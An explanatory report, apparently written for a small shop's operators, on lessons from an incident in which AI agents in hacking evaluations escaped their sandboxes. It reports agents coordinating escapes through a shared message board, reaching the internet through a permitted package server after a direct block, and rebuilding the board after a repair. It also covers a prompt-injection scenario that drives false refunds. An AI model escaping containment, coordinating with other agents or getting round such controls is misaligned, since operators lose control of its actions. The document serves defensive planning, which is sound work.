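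The models may also have carried the behaviour over. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July used a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the runs that used this family of models and locked away its weights, but it found another saved version on 29 July. In the shop, an agent's memory could carry behaviour over in the same way, as could a model that the shop has fine-tuned on the agent's past conversations.

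After stopping an agent, the shop searches for everything created under the agent's identity, including accounts, keys, scheduled jobs, email forwarding rules, code branches and memory entries. It then does the same for every other credential the agent used and every account the agent created, since those accounts may have created more accounts.

### Testing OpenAI's conclusion about independent controls

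OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping controls independent of one another. Its record supports this, especially the need for independence.

The sandboxes were separate, but many runs shared one Artifactory credential, and they all relied on the same package server. If 1,200 runs each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, whether or not the runs share anything. If the runs are isolated, about one escapes on average. If they can post instructions on a shared message board, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 can escape. Isolation between runs may not prevent the first escape, but it can stop the others from following.

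The July repair suggests that the shared server mattered more than the shared credential. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs but kept a shared server, and agents rebuilt the message board on 8 July without needing a credential. The rebuilt server still had other weaknesses, so this evidence is limited. Still, separate credentials would have been of limited use while every run could leave files that the others could read.

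OpenAI's network controls worked as configured. On 9 July, they blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then went through Artifactory, which OpenAI had permitted. The shop could make the same mistake by counting a sandbox and a package mirror as two layers of protection when the sandbox's only way out is through the mirror.

The detection system wasn't fully separate either. The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that agents used them to disable the monitoring, but the shop should keep such credentials in an account that its agents' systems can't read.

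People who run independent controls still need to share what they learn. OpenAI's staff noticed the message board twice before the July restart, and Hugging Face's tools produced signals that nobody combined. More detectors would have solved either problem only if their alerts had reached the same person.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Some of the evidence supports them. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks would therefore have removed much of the agents' reason to look for a way out. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, switching to the software and instructions it uses in its products reduced attempts to compromise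 infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that the shop's agents are much less likely to behave this way than models in an unfiltered hacking test.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI has announced changes to its research systems, some of which are still in development. Most have a cheap equivalent for the shop.

| OpenAI's change | What it addresses | The shop's version |
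|---|---|---|
| High-risk code runs in virtual machines | Agents escaped from a container on 19 July | A microVM for unattended runs |
| Separate network limits on the sandbox and the surrounding servers, which the code inside can't change | One permitted server was enough to reach the internet | A firewall rule in the hosting account, in addition to the sandbox's list |
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs, except through a service that stores copies of pages | Artifactory fetched outside pages for the agents | A mirror that contains only approved packages |
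| Decoys and automatic tests of the controls | The misuse continued from May to July | Decoy credentials and a check at the start of each session |
| A pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | The run continued after the alert of 27 June | An automatic stop, with a person's decision needed to restart |
| Tools that stop all runs of one type at once | Responders had to shut down many separate runs | One off switch for each component |

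OpenAI is also expanding its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. It says its current monitor would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this claim is easier to make now than it would have been in July. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue, so the 30-minute pause rule is probably at least as valuable as the monitor.

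Under the plan, staff who receive the most severe alerts can end an experiment themselves. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and is defining who may isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart.

### Ten minutes instead of four hours

Suppose an attacker finds a message that gets the shop's assistant to refund parcels that arrived safely, and sends it from many customer accounts at night. Each request is for the account's own order and stays within the $30 limit, so it passes the code's usual checks. The attacker gets the maximum of 25 refunds an hour.

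| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The assistant issues the first false refund |
| 02:10 | The fifth refund triggers the alert; ordinary code stops the assistant, freezes its refund queue and shows customers a contact form |
| 02:11 | The code revokes the payment key and database login, then tests that neither works |
| 02:20 | The person on duty copies the logs, prompt and agent memory to locked storage |
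| 03:00 | They list the assistant's recent refunds, emails, bug reports and memory entries, and look for the same message in earlier conversations |
| 04:00 | They cancel the false refunds and remove false entries from the memory |
| 09:00 | The assistant's owner works out why the message succeeded and adds it to the test set |
| 14:00 | The owner and a second person re-admit the assistant with new credentials and a limit of five refunds an hour |

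The damage formula gives a loss of $3,000 for four hours at this rate, as before, but only $125 for ten minutes. Since refunds come in whole numbers, the actual loss would be five refunds, or $150. If each refund waits an hour in the queue, the shop can cancel all five and lose nothing.

This result depends on the automatic stop. If the alert only paged someone who took ten minutes to respond, an attacker could take $750 by using the entire hourly allowance at once. With the automatic stop, sending requests faster only triggers the alert sooner. Without any caps, an attacker issuing one $500 refund a second would take $300,000 during a ten-minute response.

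An attacker could issue four refunds every ten minutes without triggering the alert. That would cost the shop $720 an hour, almost as much as using the full allowance. The shop therefore adds a second alert threshold of eight refunds in any hour at night, which normal traffic would reach by chance about once in 100,000 hours. The attacker can then issue at most seven refunds an hour, or $210, without triggering an alert.

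Stopping a compromised assistant after ten minutes is too late to prevent data theft. If its login could read ten customer records a second, the assistant could copy 6,000 in that time. The database should therefore limit each conversation to the logged-in customer's own orders.

Before raising the refund limit again, the shop tests the repaired assistant with 300 variations of the attacker's message. If none succeeds, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar messages would work. Attackers may write a very different message next time, so the shop keeps the alerts and the automatic stop in place after raising the limit.
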